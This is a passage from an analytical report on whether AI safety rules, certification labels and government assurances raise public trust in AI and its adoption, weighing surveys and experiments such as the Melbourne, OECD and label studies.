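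Using AI could also shape both people's trust in it and their opinion of the rules. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year without harm may conclude that the rules are good enough.

Gillespie and colleagues also fitted a larger statistical model, in which "institutional" factors were the strongest predictor of trust, with a weight of .62, followed by the expected benefits of AI, at .23. But the institutional factor combines perceived adequacy with confidence that governments, universities, hospitals and companies will use AI in the public interest, so the .62 does not measure the importance of rules. The model's outcome is acceptance of AI, meaning approval of its use, and a person can approve of AI without using it. The researchers call trust's predictors "drivers", but they state in their notes on method that readers should not infer causation.

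### What changed between 2022 and 2024

Changes over time are a better test than a single survey, because the way people in a country answer questionnaires probably changes slowly. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. They could compare answers about AI in general and its use in healthcare and hiring, though different people answered each time.

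Across the 17 countries, people's average rating of the adequacy of AI rules was 4.0 on a seven-point scale in both surveys. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while AI use at work rose. So something other than people's opinion of the rules lowered trust. The researchers suggest that people who had used AI more had learned its limits.

At a single point in time, countries where people consider AI rules more adequate also tend to trust AI more. Calculated from the published averages for all 47 countries, the correlation is .91, or .80 without the six countries where approval of the rules is highest. Between 2022 and 2024, however, changes in perceived adequacy and in willingness to rely on AI correlated at only about .30 across the 17 countries, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few cases. Rounding in the published averages may hide part of a real relationship.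 Even so, a country's opinion of its AI rules was a poor predictor of whether its trust in AI would hold up.

Germany fits the claim that opinion of AI rules and reliance on AI move together. The share of Germans who thought the rules adequate fell from 41% to 31% over the two years in which the EU adopted the AI Act, and reliance on AI fell from 4.2 to 3.6 out of seven. In Japan, by contrast, perceived adequacy rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.5, while reliance fell from 4.0 to 3.3, the steepest drop of all. In Finland, opinion of the rules got worse and reliance stayed the same.

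The German figures are also evidence against a simple version of the first link, in which passing a law is enough to reassure people. German opinion might have fallen further without the AI Act. The long debate over the Act may also have taught Germans about dangers they had not considered. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Trust in the government as regulator

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports results from a 2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Respondents rated their confidence that government agencies using AI would tailor services better, lower costs, protect personal information, keep humans in control of critical decisions, be transparent, and treat people fairly. On average, 35% were not confident in any of these six outcomes, and 22% were confident in five or all of them.

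The OECD then ran a regression to see which beliefs went with more confidence, adjusting for age, education, country and other factors. People who thought their government likely to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident in, on average, 0.75 more of the six outcomes than otherwise similar people who thought it unlikely. No other belief about government was associated with nearly as large a difference.

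| Difference between people | Extra outcomes, out of six |
|---|---|
| Expects government to regulate new technology appropriately | 0.75 |
| Knows AI well enough to explain it, compared with not knowing what it is | 0.74 |
| Expects government to balance the interests of generations | 0.40 |
| Expects the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions | 0.39 |
| Aged 18–29, compared with 50 or over | 0.35 |
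| Expects government to use personal data only legitimately | 0.25 |

The OECD calls confidence in regulation the variable with the greatest "effect", but the other rows give reason for caution. Expecting lower emissions seems unlikely to make anyone trust an AI system in a benefits office. The likelier explanation, which the OECD also raises, is that people's general view of whether their government can handle difficult problems affects their answers on both subjects. The regulation question overlaps even more with the question about trust in AI because it gives AI as its example of a new technology, and people asked twice how the same government will handle AI are likely to give similar answers.

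People who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but trust in public institutions is almost unrelated to optimism when whole countries are compared. In both Norway and Slovakia, more than 40% of people were confident in none of the six outcomes. So a government can't assume that a good general reputation will carry over to its AI systems.

The OECD singles out ten countries for high or low confidence in regulation, and these can be compared with the Melbourne study's findings on trust in AI itself.

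| Country | Expect government to regulate new technology well (OECD, 2025) | Think current AI rules adequate (Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25) | Average trust in AI, out of 7 (Gillespie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 60% | 47% | 4.1 |
| Finland | 56% | 23% | 3.2 |
| Mexico | 55% | 45% | 4.2 |
| Australia | 54% | 30% | 3.6 |
| South Korea | 54% | 37% | 4.1 |
| Estonia | 33% | 47% | 4.0 |
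| Slovenia | 33% | 41% | 3.8 |
| Ireland | 30% | 30% | 3.7 |
| Slovakia | 28% | 38% | 3.8 |
| Latvia | 26% | 52% | 4.3 |

Trust in AI averages 3.8 in the five countries that expect good regulation and 3.9 in the five that do not. Finns trust their government as a regulator but think it has not yet done enough about AI, and they trust AI least of all 47 countries in the Melbourne study. Latvians, by contrast, expect little of their government but are content with the existing rules, and they trust AI more than most Europeans do.

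Ten countries at the extremes are a small and unusual sample, and the two surveys asked about different things in different years. But the comparison suggests that confidence in a regulator can make people more demanding. A Finn who believes the state could control AI properly may be less willing to accept AI until the state does so. If so, a trusted government would gain less public trust in AI by promising rules than by enforcing them. The surveys so far mostly polled Europeans when rules had been promised but not yet enforced.

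Other polls show that trust in the government to regulate AI also depends on politics. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew Research Center results from 25 countries. In the median country, 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and was about two-thirds or more in Germany. In most countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. A change of government could therefore change trust in AI regulation even if the regulation stayed the same.

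Poushter and colleagues also found that, in 19 of the countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece the gap was 35 percentage points. The reason could be that trust in regulation makes people excited about AI, which would fit the trust claim. But it could equally be that people who like AI see little that needs controlling, and so find it easy to believe that their government can regulate it.

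*Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that a global average of 54% of people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last at 31%, while Singapore reached 81% and Indonesia 76%. HAI's longer chapter, *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026), concludes that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. Neither Singapore nor Indonesia had a general AI law like the EU's, so the highest levels of trust did not come from such a law.

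### Why "I would trust it more if" is weak evidence

Campaigners for AI laws more often quote answers to hypothetical questions. For example, in a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of British respondents expected laws to make them more comfortable with AI. In the Melbourne study, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws, regulations or policies governed its responsible use.

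The wording of both questions makes it easy to agree. Respondents give up nothing for the law, don't have to wait for it, and can imagine one that works perfectly. Few people would answer that a safeguard would make them trust AI less, though news of a law could have that effect. The questions also don't measure how much a law would increase trust. Someone who is deeply suspicious of AI and would become only slightly less so can truthfully agree and still never use a chatbot.

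The other answers in the Gillespie and colleagues survey show how little the question discriminates. Respondents considered eight assurance mechanisms.

| "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…" | Agree |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Somebody monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train their staff in safe use | 84% |
| Humans can correct or override it | 84% |
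| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable when things go wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party vouches for it | 74% |

Laws scored no higher than staff training, which companies can provide without legislation. People probably like safeguards in general, so their answers shouldn't be read as forecasts that training would build as much trust as laws. Nor can the answers be used to rank the safeguards, except perhaps to place independent assurance, which scored lower, below the others.

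More people have also given answers of this kind as trust has fallen. Between 2022 and 2024, the share who said that assurance mechanisms would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80% in the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice. In Britain, agreement that laws would increase comfort rose from 62% to 72% between the two Ada Lovelace surveys, and concern grew about all six uses of AI that both surveys covered. If people's comfort depended mainly on the rules, these increases would mean that new rules would do more to reassure people than before. They could just as well mean that more people were worried and wanted someone to act.

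The same British survey contains better evidence about what the public wants from a regulator. Eighty-eight per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Sixty-five per cent said procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable, and 61% said the same of more information about how AI had been used in a decision. These answers are hypothetical too, but they concern specific measures that a government could introduce and then survey the public about again.

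Respondents said they would trust AI more with a law in place, and the EU offers a rough check on that prediction. A law governing AI was in force across the Union when Gillespie and colleagues ran their survey, but trust in Germany, France and the Netherlands had fallen since 2022. This doesn't prove the prediction wrong, because most respondents did not know they had such a law.

### When distrust comes first

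Surveys may overstate how much regulation builds trust in AI, since optimism can make rules look better than they are. They may also understate it if, as Guitton and colleagues argue, distrust helps to produce regulation, because the strictest laws would then appear where people trust AI least.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine whether distrust is linked to demand for rules. The survey measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. The paper compares people of similar age, income, education, politics and experience with AI.

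People who trusted AI less wanted more restriction. Each additional standard deviation of trust in AI systems was associated with 0.37 standard deviations less support for a slowdown and 0.39 less for bans. People who trusted AI companies more also supported both less. After accounting for perceived risk, the figures for trust in AI systems fell to 0.18 and 0.16, and perceived risk was the strongest predictor by a wide margin. So distrustful people seem to want rules largely because they expect AI to do harm, which is a sensible reason to want a safety law.

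Among people with equal trust in AI and in the companies that make it, those who trusted government more were more supportive of restrictions. Each standard deviation of extra trust in government went with .23 more support for a slowdown and .20 more for bans, whereas trust in AI went with less support. Without adjusting for trust in AI and in companies, people who said they trusted governments were somewhat less likely to support restrictions, because they also tended to trust AI and its makers. The strongest supporters of regulation are probably people who fear AI and believe that the state can control it.

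Bullock and colleagues say their data could not test causation. Slowdowns and bans also go further than most safety regulation. But the study's results fit the international pattern. Finland had the lowest average trust in AI of the 47 countries in the Melbourne study and the strongest demand for regulation, while India had almost the highest trust and the weakest demand.

Comparing people by their opinion of the rules probably exaggerates how much regulation builds trust, because optimists approve of both AI and the rules. Comparing countries by their actual laws could hide a real effect, because countries with worried publics pass stricter laws. Low trust in Europe is therefore poor evidence that the AI Act has failed to reassure people, and the .67 correlation is poor evidence that rules do reassure them.

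### South Korea before its law took effect

South Korea is one of the few places where researchers could measure trust before and after a general AI law. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's register of national AI policies. All the Korean survey figures here come from before the act took effect in January 2026, so they can serve only as a baseline for measuring its effects.

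Koreans' opinion of AI regulation improved well before any duty applied. In the Melbourne study, their rating of its adequacy rose from 3.4 to 4.0 out of seven between 2022 and the winter of 2024–25, the largest rise in the 17 countries. Researchers did most of the 2024–25 fieldwork before the Assembly voted or within three weeks afterwards, so the Act can explain little of the rise, although the long debate over it may have contributed. Koreans' willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1, which might count as a modest success because reliance fell in 12 of the 17 countries. But reliance also held steady in Finland, where opinion of the rules worsened.

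The OECD found a similar improvement. The share of Koreans who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately rose by 12 points between 2023 and 2025, to 54%, the biggest gain in its survey. The vote on the Act took place between the two surveys. This is the closest the international data come to suggesting that promising a law can raise confidence in the regulator. But the share also rose by at least five points in Australia, Switzerland and Britain, none of which had passed a general AI law, and the OECD had slightly reworded its question.

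If Korean trust rises after January 2026, it will be hard to credit the new law without accounting for a trend that had already begun. Because the science ministry is deferring most fines, the first surveys after that date will mostly measure how Koreans feel about the law before anyone has seen a company punished under it.

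## Experiments that show people rules, safeguards or labels

Surveys cannot show whether a rule raises trust in AI, because people who like AI also tend to approve of the rules. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears about a rule, so that optimists, rich people and people who trust their government are split roughly equally between those who hear about it and those who don't.

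Researchers have tested how laws (including the EU's privacy law), safeguards such as human review, and certification labels affect trust. Labels, which show users that a product has met a stated standard, usually raised trust, but a government's general assurances about its own AI did not.

Even well-run experiments of this kind differ from real life. Participants judged products and projects they could not try, and they said what they intended to do instead of doing it. The researchers did not check a month later whether the effect had lasted. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly.

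Researchers also make sure that people read the message, whereas most people in the Melbourne survey did not know of any AI law. If a label raises trust by one point among shoppers who notice it, and one in five does, average trust rises by only 0.2 points. The experiments therefore measure roughly the largest short-term effect that knowing about a rule or label could have on trust.

### What Belgians made of their government's assurances

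The clearest negative result comes from a Belgian study, *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, in which Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest asked whether a government can convince citizens that a particular AI project deserves trust. All participants read about three uses of AI by the federal government: spotting damaged roads, predicting which tax returns are fraudulent, and following crowds at events through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and data security, and that it is not always clear why a program reaches a decision.

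The control group read nothing more. In the first experiment, the other participants also read one or more of these messages:

- **Law:** the government had hired independent data lawyers to supervise the projects and would create a legal basis for what public bodies may and may not do with AI.
- **Ethics:** AI decisions must always be fully explainable, and the government may use AI only in citizens' interest, for example to catch major fraud but not minor mistakes.
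- **Data:** the government would use only data it had gathered itself or, in another version, only anonymised data from companies.

Each combination of these messages had its own group, for a total of 12. A second experiment used eight groups and three other messages. One promised that a trained civil servant would check every result before a final decision, another promised extra checks on projects with a high risk of discrimination, and the third described a tamper-proof record of everyone who opened the data.

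None of this made much difference to people's trust in the projects, support for the policy, or willingness to hand over personal data. In preliminary results from the first experiment, reported in an earlier set of slides called *Considering fairness in a broader sense*, no group differed significantly from the control group on any of these measures. In the second experiment, the messages about fairness and data security together seemed to raise trust slightly, but the result was not robust.

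According to the slides, the two experiments had 891 and 597 participants, or about 75 per group. A comparison of two groups that small would usually miss a difference of less than about 0.45 standard deviations. Comparing everyone who read the legal message with everyone who did not is more sensitive, because each side then has about 445 people and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would normally show up. The Belgian result therefore makes a large effect very unlikely but does not rule out a slight one.

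Participants' existing views predicted their answers far better than what they had just read. Those who worried more about privacy trusted the projects less, supported them less and were less willing to share data. People who had experienced discrimination were also less trusting and less supportive, though no less willing to share data. Those who trusted the government or AI in general were more willing to share data. One participant, who recalled losing benefits because a computer had switched a date between them and their mother, would have little reason to be reassured by a paragraph about data lawyers.

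These prior attitudes were not randomly assigned, so they may be proxies for other factors, such as education or dealings with the tax office. But the results fit what Kleizen and colleagues heard in interviews. Officials expected a project's safeguards to earn it trust, while campaign groups paid little attention to individual projects and judged government AI by the scandals they remembered. The researchers conclude that ethical guidelines may be useful mainly for preventing such scandals over the long term. This is the cautious version of the trust claim that GovAI put to the European Commission, and an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot test it.

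### Labels on products

Experiments with labels have supported the first link much more strongly. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) showed the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss mark, to a group of 302 people that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. To get the label, a company has outside auditors check its service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

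Each participant chose a low-stakes AI system, such as a music recommender, and a high-stakes one, such as a medical diagnosis tool. They rated both, learned about the label, and then rated both again, this time with the label.

| Rating out of 100 | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
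| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label raised trust in the high-stakes systems more, but people still trusted them less with the label than they trusted a music recommender or route planner without it.

Every participant saw the label, so the study had no randomised control group. Between the two ratings, the researchers asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. About 71% said yes before rating the labelled systems, so a wish to be consistent may explain part of the gain. The reported effect sizes, 0.27 to 0.51, make the gains look larger than they are because they divide each gain by the standard deviation of the changes in ratings. Dividing by the standard deviation of the original ratings, which is closer to how researchers usually compare two separate groups, gives gains of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

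de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, did use random assignment, in three studies. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a badge for "trustworthy AI" with an explanation of it, and the rest did not. A more detailed badge, which the researchers introduced in their second study, also listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group drew up in 2019. Participants then rated the system's competence, its goodwill and integrity, and their own intention to use such systems. The table gives the difference the badge made, in points on a seven-point scale.

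| Participants | Badge | Perceived competence | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, recruited through social media and messages | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 232, recruited the same way | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| The same 232 | Detailed | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 846, chosen to match the UK population | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The last row deserves the most weight because the first two samples were mostly people in their twenties living in Germany, recruited through the researchers' own channels. Among the 846 Britons, who also judged systems for university admissions, music and television series, the same detailed badge had about a third of the effect it had in the sample of 232. The effect was still substantial, at 0.4 standard deviations for intention and 0.7 for perceived competence.

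Even that figure may be too high for ordinary shopping. The British control group read that some AI systems had earned a certification label and that this one "has not received a certification label". The researchers therefore compared a certified system with one that participants knew was uncertified, whereas most shoppers would not think about certification.

The badge seems to have created a general good impression. It raised agreement that MyJob was competent, which a test could establish, but it also raised scores on a scale that included whether the system "cares about my well-being". It worked equally well for a hiring system and a music recommender, though participants agreed that hiring had far higher stakes. de Almeida and colleagues suggest that people use a label as a shortcut, assuming that the certifier has already accounted for the risk. An unearned badge would work the same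 way, since none of the systems in the studies existed.

The researchers also calculated that trust accounted for the badge's effect on intention, but they randomised only the badge, so the calculation cannot establish that trust caused the intention.

### Scores instead of badges

Unlike a badge, which can only raise a product's standing, a score can also lower it. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a traffic-light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low. The 100 participants, from Germany and Austria, each judged 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some labelled and some not. Pfeuffer assigned the labels to products at random.

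Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose as the label went from red to yellow to green, and people would pay more for a product with a better score. Advertising slogans had no effect on any of these ratings. The label did not change how people rated the brand, but each brand appeared only once in the main task, and Pfeuffer thinks repeated exposure might be needed. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted green products more, and red products less, than others did.

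Labelled and unlabelled products were mixed together, so participants could have taken a missing label as a bad sign, but they rated the unlabelled products about as highly as those with a yellow light. Pfeuffer argues that people who lack information assume a middling level of trustworthiness. Average trust in unlabelled products was about 2.5 out of 5, below the midpoint of 3, so participants were not just ticking the middle of the scale.

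This is close to Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers treat every car as average because they can't tell them apart. If people believed a safety score, they would trust careful makers more and careless ones less. This also suggests that a label's effect on total trust depends on the grades products receive. If most AI products deserved a red light, an honest scheme would reduce trust in AI overall. That would be useful to buyers, but it isn't what governments have in mind when they promise that safety rules will speed up adoption.

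A weakness of the test is that it favours the label, because anyone who sees red, yellow and green lights on 12 of 16 otherwise similar fridges and voice assistants can tell what the researcher is interested in. Participants knew that the light summarised the seven European requirements, and they accepted the grades although Pfeuffer deliberately did not tell them how the grades were set.

### What a label does to everything without one

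The British study by de Almeida and colleagues also tested whether certifying one system harms its uncertified rivals. Some participants rated a system with the badge, then a different system that they were told had no certification. Others rated the same two systems with no badge on either.

| Rating of the uncertified second system, out of 7 | After a certified system | After an uncertified one |
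|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Goodwill and integrity | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 3.03 | 3.32 |

Perceived competence and intention are 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations lower. The differences in goodwill and integrity could be due to chance.

A gain for certified products is therefore not necessarily a gain for AI as a whole. The badge raised intention to use the certified system by 0.64 points and lowered intention to use the uncertified one by 0.29. If every product in a market gained or lost by those amounts, average intention would rise only if more than about 31% of products had the badge, so a voluntary scheme that certified one product in ten would lower it. Buyers might move to the certified products, in which case use would fall less or rise more than the average suggests, and the makers of uncertified products would have a reason to apply.

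How much a product loses by having no label probably depends on how people learn that the label is missing. The product suffered when de Almeida and colleagues told people outright that it had no label, but when Pfeuffer left the label off without comment, people assumed the product was average. If the law required every high-risk product to carry a mark, a missing mark would be informative. Under a new voluntary scheme, it may mean only that the firm is small or the certifier is slow.

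### Human review, appeals and accuracy

Safety rules for AI usually contain several safeguards, and some may reassure people more than others. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used a conjoint experiment in December 2019 to measure their separate effects. The 2,143 participants, all in the UK, repeatedly chose between two ways of using AI to decide on work visas or parking permits, whose features varied at random. The researchers then calculated how much each feature changed the chance that people would pick an option.

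| Change in a system | Visas | Parking permits, little official discretion | Parking permits, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the AI's decisions correct, instead of 80% | +18 points | +15 | +11 |
| Applicants can appeal | +9 | +11 | +12 |
| Government does not keep or share personal data | not tested | +7 | +8 |
| Details of the algorithm available | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
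| £100 per application, instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

Human review, the safeguard that officials most often advertise, was among the least important. It brought a small but clear gain for visas and a borderline gain of three points for parking. Where officials had much discretion, participants did not want them doing most of the deciding, perhaps because they feared favouritism more than software. Human review also did not make up for a system's other faults, as people disliked an inaccurate system about as much whether or not an official took part in the decision.

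The right to appeal mattered two to twelve times as much as having officials make most of the decision. A law can guarantee both, so this is useful evidence about what a law should contain to gain public acceptance. Accuracy mattered even more, but participants saw it as a number in a table, which citizens rarely do. Participants were also choosing between systems, and a person can prefer the one with an appeal while distrusting both.

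The evidence on data protection is mixed. Horvath and colleagues found that people preferred systems that kept their data private. But *AI-driven public services and the privacy paradox* reports that 1,048 people were about equally willing to download a government AI app however much personal information it required, even though they had said they were concerned about privacy. Privacy may have little effect on people's choices unless they can compare two systems.

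### Telling people that a safeguard is missing

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested the opposite kind of message with about 1,200 people in the UK. Participants read either how officials handle tax returns, welfare claims or bail decisions, or how AI could do this work and what the benefits would be. Some of those who read about AI also read a paragraph about one risk: the state would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, people could not properly challenge the decisions, or nobody could see how the AI reached them. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and locked the button to the next page for 30 seconds so that people would read the text.

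Reading only about the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21, the level with human officials, to 3.71. Adding a paragraph on any one of the three risks lowered trust to below 3.21. The feeling of losing control over government decisions, on a scale of 1 to 7, rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 5.4 with each of the risks. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

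People reacted strongly to the absence of safeguards, while the Belgians hardly reacted to their presence. One explanation is that bad news affects trust more than reassurance does. The Belgian participants had all just read that experts had doubts about privacy and data security, and the government's assurances may have been too weak to offset that. The legal message even opened with the government acknowledging "that there are legal concerns". But the two experiments were run in different countries and measured trust in different things, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that bad news has the larger effect.

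If the asymmetry is real, a safety law that alerts people to a danger could lower their trust overall. The Belgian experiment could not detect this harm, because its control group had also read about the doubts.

### Who has to issue the certificate

Participants in the label studies had to rely on the certifier's judgment, and the researchers made the certifier sound reliable. In the British study, a specialist foundation awarded the badge after a panel of experts had checked the system against the Commission's criteria. De Almeida and colleagues did not compare this issuer with any other, so their results show only what a credible certifier could do. A real certifier would first have to earn that credibility.

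The 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed in Switzerland insisted that the certifier have no financial ties to the companies it certifies. One wanted a non-governmental organisation "without any vested interest". They also wanted to know who had written the criteria, and several warned that too many competing labels would confuse people, as had happened with organic food. Only two of the 12 thought that the criterion "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected, so a label can reassure people who misunderstand what the certifier tested.

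Experiments on financial technology give better evidence on issuers. *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens’ trust in firms* (2023) reports two survey experiments in which a total of 1,195 people read about an invented financial technology company under different kinds of regulation. The working-paper version, *Varieties of Regulatory Regimes and their Effect on Public Trust*, describes nine kinds. Of the experiments described here, these come closest to testing the first link directly, because the researchers varied the regulation itself. People trusted the company more when a state regulator existed, and less when the industry regulated itself or nobody regulated it. But when people considered the regulator trustworthy, they trusted the company more if the regulator relied on the company's pledges instead of strict oversight.

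Maman (2022), in *Do Regulators’ Democratic Qualities increase Willingness to Trust Companies?*, asked 1,984 people about an invented app with full access to their financial data, and varied four democratic qualities of the regulator. Only inclusiveness directly raised trust in the company. A regulator with all four qualities raised it indirectly, because people trusted that regulator more. These results fit the view of Knowles and Richards, and of Leidorf-Tidå and König in *Designing for trust*, that people judge the overseers of AI and not the systems.

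Neither financial study was about AI, but in finance, as with AI, a company wants access to something valuable and the user cannot see what the company does with it. People seem to want a certifier or regulator that is independent of the company. It need not be the state, as the foundation in the British study shows, though state regulation did better than industry self-regulation.

### Why the labels worked and the Belgian messages did not

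Small, unrepresentative samples explain part of the size of the positive results, but not why there was an effect at all. The badge raised trust far more among the 232 people recruited through social media than among the 846 Britons. But the British sample was large and matched the population, and the effect there was still big enough that the Belgian experiments would probably have detected one like it.

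Another possible explanation is that people are open to persuasion about consumer products but have fixed views about the state. None of the label experiments put a label on a government system, so resistance to the state could be part of the answer. But opinions about government AI changed when Wuttke and colleagues described its benefits or its risks. The badge also worked as well for hiring and university admissions as for music, so its effect does not depend on the subject being trivial.

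The evidence is mixed for a third explanation, that labels increase trust but telling people about laws doesn't. The Belgian message about a legal basis for AI had no effect, which fits this explanation. But people trusted the financial company more after reading that a state regulator oversaw it, even though the product carried no label.

What separates the successes from the failure more cleanly is who was vouching for whom, and what they were saying.

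| Experiment | Who vouched for whom | What people learned | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleizen and colleagues | A government for its own projects | It has rules and checks, or will have them | No clear change |
| Scharowski and colleagues | A foundation for other organisations' systems | The system passed an audit | Rose |
| de Almeida and colleagues | A foundation for other organisations' systems | The system passed an expert check | Rose |
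| *Varieties of regulatory regimes* | A state regulator for a company | Somebody outside the company oversees it | Rose |

The Belgian government was overseeing its own tax software, and most of its messages described a procedure. Readers still had to work out whether that procedure would make the software fairer. The labels stated the result directly, which was that somebody had checked the product and it had passed. Horvath and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since people cared much more about how often a system was right than about how officials and the software shared the work.

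Both label studies combined independence with a finished verdict, and the Belgian messages had neither, so it is not yet clear which matters more. The financial experiments suggest that independence does, because oversight raised trust there without any verdict on the product. Part of the labels' effect may also come from participants repeating the badge's wording, since they saw "trustworthy AI" and were then asked whether the system was trustworthy.

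If independence is what matters, whether a safety law reassures people could depend on who assesses the products. A law under which an outside body tests each product and marks the ones that pass would resemble the label experiments. The EU's AI Act does this only in part, because it lets some providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Those providers would be vouching for their own products when they apply the mark, which is closer to what the Belgian government tried.

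## Whether trust decides if people and firms use AI

In the label experiments, people trusted certified products more and said they would use them more. Regulation would increase adoption through trust only if people also acted on what they said, and did so because of their trust. People who trust AI use it more, but use has grown quickly in years when trust fell, and workers who avoid AI seldom cite distrust. Trust probably matters most when users can't check what a system does before they depend on it.

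### Why models of technology use include trust

In the Melbourne survey of 47 countries, trust in AI and use of AI correlated at .48, which means that about 23% of the variation in use (.48 squared) is associated with differences in trust. Among employees, trust in AI at work and frequency of use at work correlated at .46. The benefits people expect or have experienced correlated with use slightly less strongly, at about .40.

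Researchers who study why people take up a technology often start from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. As *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications* explains, it rests on two beliefs, that a technology is useful and that it is easy to use. These shape a person's attitude and, through it, their intention to use the technology. A later model, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, combines eight older theories and has four predictors:

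- performance expectancy, the belief that the technology will improve one's work, which is close to usefulness
- effort expectancy, or ease of use
- social influence, such as what colleagues and managers expect
- facilitating conditions, such as training, equipment and support

Neither model originally included trust. Researchers added it later, and *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) notes that trust matters more in uncertain situations.

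The best evidence that trust matters comes from medicine. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Dingel, Kleine and colleagues, 2024) pooled 17 studies of health workers' intention to use AI that helps with diagnosis or treatment. Intention had a correlation of .73 with trust and .66 with performance expectancy. The study then used three models that included trust, each with a different extra predictor, to estimate how much each predictor contributed to what the model explained.

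| Extra predictor in the model | Variation in intention explained | Trust's share of that | Performance expectancy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal innovativeness | 54% | 35% | 23% |
| Perceived risk | 60% | 33% | 19% |
| Anxiety about AI | 63% | 29% | 19% |

Trust ranked first in every model, but its lead may come partly from the questions used to measure it. One statement used to measure trust is "I believe AI could provide completely accurate diagnosis assistant service". A doctor who agrees is saying that the tool works, which is also a reason to call it useful. The studies also measured intention to use AI far more often than actual use. Only three samples, with 478 people in total, allowed a comparison of the two. Intention and use correlated at .85 after correction for measurement error, but 478 people is a small sample for a claim about medicine.

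Larger reviews suggest that people trust AI largely because they find it useful. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes in the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies with 36,403 participants. People one standard deviation higher on perceived usefulness were .75 standard deviations higher on trust, and people one standard deviation higher on trust were .43 standard deviations higher on intention to use AI. If finding AI useful does lead people to trust it, a safety rule that doesn't make a product more useful can affect only the part of trust that comes from other sources.

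Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Risk Paradox and Trust-Mediated Adoption of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 55 samples of health workers and students. Performance expectancy, the belief that a tool will improve one's work, predicted intention to use medical AI at .31 directly and another .10 through trust, so about a quarter of its effect came through trust. Once the model included the other factors, perceived risk had no clear relationship with intention. Safety rules aim to reduce risk, so this is a bad sign for the claim that they build the trust adoption needs, although lower risk could still increase intention by raising trust.

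Results also vary a lot between places. *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* reports a coefficient of .02 for trust, compared with .23 for performance expectancy and .51 for awareness and knowledge of AI, in a model with nine or more predictors. When a model includes so many overlapping beliefs, a small change in the questions can raise one coefficient and lower another.

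These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a safety label could increase use. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) pooled studies in universities and found that intention predicted use at .52. Multiplying this by the .43 association between trust and intention gives about .22. The Swiss label raised trust by at most 0.3 standard deviations, so it would raise use by at most about 0.07 standard deviations. If half of all people already use a product and their use follows a bell curve, that adds two or three users for every hundred people who see the label. This estimate is generous because it treats every correlation as a cause and ignores people who never notice the label.

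### Use rose while trust fell

In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI at least every few months, but only 46% were willing to trust it. So at least 20% of people, or about three in ten users, used AI without being willing to trust it. The real share must be higher, because some people who trust AI don't use it.

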